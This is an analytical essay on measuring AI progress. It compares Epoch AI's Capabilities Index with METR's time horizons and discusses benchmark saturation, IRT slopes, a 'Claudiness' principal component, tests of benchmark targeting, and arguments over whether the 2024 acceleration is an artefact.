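Epoch AI, which made FrontierMath, released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest part, Tier 4, now has 43 problems. In a basket index, such a correction would change every model's total by an amount that depends on the test's weight. In a stitched index, it should mostly change the benchmark's estimated difficulty, as long as Epoch AI treats the corrected version as a new test or reruns the older models on it.

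The index could apparently accommodate this, because the first edition's data already list a dated version of the test, "FrontierMath-2025-02-28-Private", as its own entry. Epoch AI does not explain in its description of the index what it did with scores on the uncorrected problems.

Tier 4 stayed useful only briefly after the correction. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% early in 2026, GPT-5.5 about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for Astra in September, or 42 of the 43 problems. Astra then solved the last one, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

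Plotting these results against the models' ECI scores gives a difficulty of about 156 and a slope of nearly 0.4. The estimate is rough, partly because Opus 4.5's score may predate the correction. But the slope is clearly steep, so a model needs few extra ECI points to go from failing almost everything on the test to solving almost everything.

### What still supports the top of the scale

The slope determines how long a benchmark remains useful. Raising a score from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 logits, or 4.4/*α* points on the index. The last column converts these points into time at 14 points a year.

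| Benchmark | Slope | ECI points from 10% to 90% | Time for the frontier to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 0.37 | 12 | 10 months |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 21 | 18 months |
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 55 | almost 4 years |

An index needs both steep and shallow tests, but it constantly needs new steep ones. If each steep test lasts a year and a half, keeping six in use means adding four a year. The number of benchmarks in the ECI rose only from 39 in the first edition to 41 in June 2026, by Epoch AI's count, though Epoch may also have replaced some benchmarks.

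The total overstates how many tests matter for frontier models. Sixteen of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' list came out before 2023, and most of those are tests of general knowledge and common sense on which strong models get nearly perfect scores. Among the newer components, Fable 5's score of 87% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 is still just inside the 10–90% band. The WeirdML curve reaches 90% at an ECI of 173, which frontier models would pass in about March 2027 at the present pace.

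Harder tests exist outside the documented list. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer's graphical interface. Both scores are in the informative range. The original OSWorld was in Ho and colleagues' data, so some models may have scores on both versions that could be used to link them.

It is less clear whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 62.7% with its standard software on the same day. The first score would add almost no information to an index, while the second would add a lot. Epoch AI would have to use the same set-up for every model, because otherwise some models would get credit for the quality of their software.

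The maths version of the index will probably degrade first, because Epoch AI still fits it by least squares, which makes a score of 98% less than 1% as informative as a score of 50%. With Tier 4 saturated, the maths scores of models stronger than Astra will depend almost entirely on whatever room for improvement remains in Tiers 1–3, until Epoch AI adds something harder.

Replacing tests can also change what the index measures. The forum essay *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) refits the data with four abilities per model instead of one. The older question-answering benchmarks fall under one ability, "Legacy QA", and the other three are agentic work, scientific knowledge and "fluid intelligence". If that division is real, the ECI mostly measured question answering in its early years and now measures more agentic work, so a point gained in 2023 is a different kind of progress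 from a point gained in 2026. But the four-ability fit is unstable, because four of its ten runs settled on a different solution. That solution moved the projected dates for AI to match various groups of people by between a few months and several years.

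## Arguments over what the agreement between the scales shows

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when the ECI and the time horizon show similar trends. Epoch AI describes the 2024 acceleration in its index as consistent with the acceleration in METR's time horizons, which suggests that each supports the other. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability* (August 2026), calls the two charts essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. He suspects that a flaw shared by both sets of tests could explain the acceleration.

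### The case for mutual support

The two methods have different weak points. The 38 benchmarks Ho and colleagues used do not include METR's tasks, so an error in METR's human times could not have affected their index. Their capability scores still accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and they found speed-ups of similar size on both scales.

A commenter on LessWrong, where Lewis posted the essay as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compared this to intelligence testing. People who do well on puzzles made of arbitrary shapes tend to do well on other mental tests too, which suggests that the tests have something in common, even though such puzzles look like a poor measure of intelligence. (The commenter gave the correlation between the ECI and the horizon as 0.85, but that is the paper's R², so the correlation is about 0.92.) Lewis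 agreed that this is partial validation. He thinks it shows that a model with a higher score is probably better, but not how much better.

### Shared inputs

Epoch AI has since added METR Time Horizons to the index, which has about 50 components. The index also includes OSWorld 2.0, one of the harder tests on which the strongest models can still improve.

Comparisons between recent ECI scores and METR's horizons are therefore slightly circular. Suppose METR's result alone would place a model 5 points above the level its other scores imply. That result would raise the model's ECI by a third of a point if it were one of 15 equally informative scores, and by a full point if it were one of five. The R² of 0.85 is unaffected because it came from the older data.

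The indirect overlap is larger, because SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode and GSO are all in the index and test software work, as most of METR's tasks do. Developers train their models heavily for this work, so both scales could rise quickly while other skills lagged. One commenter on Lewis's essay said that models' grammar and vocabulary had improved but their writing had not. Another thought the largest models had improved a little, and blamed the slow progress on the labs' focus on code and maths.

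The forum post *Measuring is not enough anymore* argues that the time horizon also helps cause the progress it tracks. It compares the horizon to Moore's law, which predicted steady growth in the number of components on a chip and which chip companies treated as a pace they had to match. If AI developers treat the horizon trend the same way, the progress is still real, but it is steady partly because they are aiming to match the trend.

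### Correlations between models years apart

Almost any two tests will agree that a model from 2025 is better than one from 2019. Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlation, which depends only on how each benchmark orders the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI sees the small difference as a reason to use a single scale. But it included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, and two random orderings of five models have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

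Epoch AI also cautions that benchmarks covering many years tend to show higher correlations. It gives the example of METR's time horizon, which covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

A hypothetical example shows how much the correlation between two tests can depend on the range of release dates. Suppose models improve by 14 points a year, and each test has an independent error of about 3 points. The correlation is 0.98 for models released evenly over six years but 0.5 for models released over nine months, although the tests are equally accurate in both cases.

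The real scores behave similarly. For the eight models compared earlier on both scales, the correlation between the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon is 0.98. But each measure also has a correlation of 0.99 with release date. When a straight-line trend over time is subtracted from both, the correlation falls to about 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero with only eight models.

This does not show that the scales disagree. All eight models were at or near the frontier, so they differed little from the trend, and measurement error could hide those differences. A sample with small and large models released in the same months would be a better test.

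### One ability or several

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham (2025) used principal component analysis to examine how much a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first sum gave the benchmarks positive weights and accounted for about half the variation. The second accounted for only slightly more than it would in random data, and the rest looked like noise. The table shows the second sum's main weights.

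| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second sum |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer's graphical interface | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer's graphical interface | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
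| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

Burnham called this second component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. He filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

A profile like this would make the index and the horizon diverge. Suppose a model performs 5 points above its general level on agentic tasks and 5 points below it on vision and maths. If the index contains equal amounts of informative evidence from both groups, the differences cancel out in the model's ECI. METR's tasks are mostly agentic, so at 5 points per doubling the model's horizon would be twice as long as its ECI implies. A model with the opposite profile would have a horizon half as long as its ECI implies, so two models with the same ECI could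 have horizons that differ by a factor of four. The real gaps are smaller. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same ECI, and Opus 4.5's horizon is about 1.5 times as long.

Adding agentic benchmarks to the index would raise the ECI of models that are good at agentic tasks, which would reduce this disagreement but also make those models appear to have improved. This may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.4 points between editions, although Epoch AI changed other things at the same time.

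Burnham suggests two explanations for the dominant first component. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all at once. Past benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. If the contingent explanation is right, the index and the horizon could diverge as soon as developers stopped investing in some skills. Burnham considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not produce exceptional results in advanced maths.

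Other studies of language models have found different numbers of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two from 2023, one of which found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and the other a single ability. It attributes the conflict partly to test collections that cover too little of what intelligence involves.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used much more data, including answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. It compared six possible structures. A general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark best predicted answers left out of the fit. That structure ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single general ability. Some questions remained related even after accounting for these abilities, which violates an assumption of IRT.

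This supports a general scale but suggests that its intervals are too narrow. The ECI treats anything specific to one benchmark as noise, and METR's suite consists largely of one collection, HCAST, whose tasks may require an ability specific to that collection. The evidence for frontier models is indirect, because many of the 4,000 models were variants of a few base models.

### Testing whether developers target benchmarks

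If developers train for the tests they advertise, their models should look stronger on those tests than on others. To test this, Ho and colleagues classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had published a result on it. By this definition, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are optimized-for, while WeirdML and GeoBench are not.

They selected nine benchmarks that developers report and ten that developers do not, all from 2024 onwards so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. They then estimated models' capabilities separately from each group, including one benchmark in both groups to link the scales, and repeated this with different linking benchmarks.

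On average, models scored 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group, or about 3 ECI points. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year, this is more than a fifth of a year of progress, or about two and a half months, although they describe it as a sixth of a year.

Chance could explain the difference, because random splits of the benchmarks, 100 for each linking benchmark, often produced a gap as large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference is not significant evidence of targeting.

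The result does not rule out targeting either. If the gaps from random splits are roughly normal, a p-value of 0.22 means the standard error is at least 0.1 units. The data are then consistent with a true advantage of 0.3 units, which is more than six months of progress. The average could also hide strong targeting by a single developer.

A gap between a model's scores on reported and unreported tests is an imperfect sign that its developer targeted the reported ones. Developers may choose to publish the tests on which their models do well, which would create a gap without any targeting. They may also train on software tasks in general, which would raise scores on both reported and unreported software tests and leave no gap. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate how far these models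 trail proprietary ones.

METR's suite offers some protection, because about 85% of its tasks are private. But private tasks can still resemble those that developers train on.

Targeting matters less for measuring growth than for comparing models. If it adds the same 3 points to every model's score, the slope of the trend does not change. It would make progress falsely appear to accelerate only if it became more effective over time.

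### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Lewis's main objection would apply even if nobody targeted the tests. Showing that progress is speeding up requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal improvements, just as each degree Celsius is the same change in temperature. He argues that neither measure provides such a scale.

The distances between models in the ECI depend on the assumed logistic curve. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. The logistic curve makes the second gap twice as large as the first, while a straight line makes it 1.65 times as large. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models. Lewis accepts that the choice between the usual curves has little effect on the overall trend, so his objection matters most for claims about exact rates.

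Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument about evaluations in general, that a score is evidence of capability only given some theory of what capability is. Under IRT, two AI systems with the same accuracy can have different abilities if they fail on different questions. IRT also treats errors as random, while AI systems can fail systematically when a question's wording, the settings or the surrounding context changes. Such failures affect both scales. A better prompt could raise a model's success on many METR tasks at once, and METR's confidence interval, calculated by resampling tasks and attempts, would not include that effect.

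The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis doubts that capability is proportional to it. Claude Opus 4.5 has a corrected horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from the start of computing to Opus 4.5. Any quantity that more than doubles gains more in that step than it had gained before, so a steady exponential trend would keep producing such comparisons.

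Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially partly because the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. Jo and Wilson describe a widely used model of human response times with this form, in which the logarithm of the time depends on the demands of the question minus the speed of the person. Steady progress in the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete would then appear as exponential growth in hours.

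One commenter replied that the solution is to take the logarithm of the horizon, which makes the trend straight. Lewis answered that this makes the chart easier to read but does not show whether the thing people care about follows the horizon or its logarithm. The data cannot settle that question. An economist estimating how much paid work a model could replace may have good reasons to use hours, while someone comparing the difficulty of problems may prefer the logarithm.

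### Whether a shared artefact caused the 2024 acceleration

Lewis also proposes a way in which both scales could show a false acceleration. Around 2024, test designers introduced many benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers released models that were good at them. This would have shifted the index towards the new models' strengths. He finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty in Epoch AI's older fit. WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration.

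He sees a similar change within METR's suite, where the shortest tasks are mostly single-step questions from SWAA and the longer ones are mostly HCAST projects, which require many steps to go right. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 98%, their chances of completing a 20-step project are 36% and 67%. Small gains in reliability could therefore produce large gains on HCAST, and the trend would bend upwards as models moved from SWAA tasks to HCAST tasks.

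This would also explain why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell when METR replaced its failures on short tasks with successes.

Lewis describes his evidence as "far from conclusive". The newer benchmarks may have steeper slopes, which the ECI's formula can represent without distorting models' capabilities. Older benchmarks may also appear to have shallow slopes because most models in the data are too strong for them.

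Another reason for doubt is that the distortion METR's experiment revealed is much too small to explain the gap between a doubling time of 89 days and METR's rate since 2019. Replacing the short-task failures changed Opus 4.6's horizon by about 0.4 doublings, but over two years the gap amounts to more than four doublings.

Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult. Frontier models' time horizons rose through most of that range between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, so the difficulty of the tasks they could do increased less over that period than their horizons suggest. Correcting for this would make the acceleration after 2024 look larger.

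The artefact remains more plausible for the ECI, because the mix of skills in its benchmarks did change. Separating that change from real progress would require tests that measure the same skills in 2023 and 2026, but few benchmarks stay useful for that long.

### Reasons for preferring either measure

The index's main advantage is the amount and variety of its data, which covers about 200 models on tests of many subjects. Ho and colleagues point out that it reuses existing results, so it is much cheaper than timing people. It is therefore better suited to comparing developers or estimating the pace of progress. But it can give a low ECI to specialised models that are very capable in their field.

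The time horizon is measured in a unit that non-specialists can understand, and METR's tasks resemble paid work more closely than exam questions do. But the time assigned to a task depends on the people METR times. Lewis notes that a two-hour task could become a one-hour or four-hour task with stronger or weaker testers. The horizon also does not translate directly into productivity. According to Lewis, as the horizon rose from about one hour to five, the effect of AI on programmers in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to perhaps a 20% speed-up, with many caveats.

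For questions about AI's effects on work, Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad measure, because people already know why revenue or unemployment matters. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking particular milestones, AI usage and what people will pay, and comparing models' sample outputs side by side to judge how much they have improved. But usage and revenue data arrive later than test scores, and also depend on prices and how quickly firms adopt new tools.
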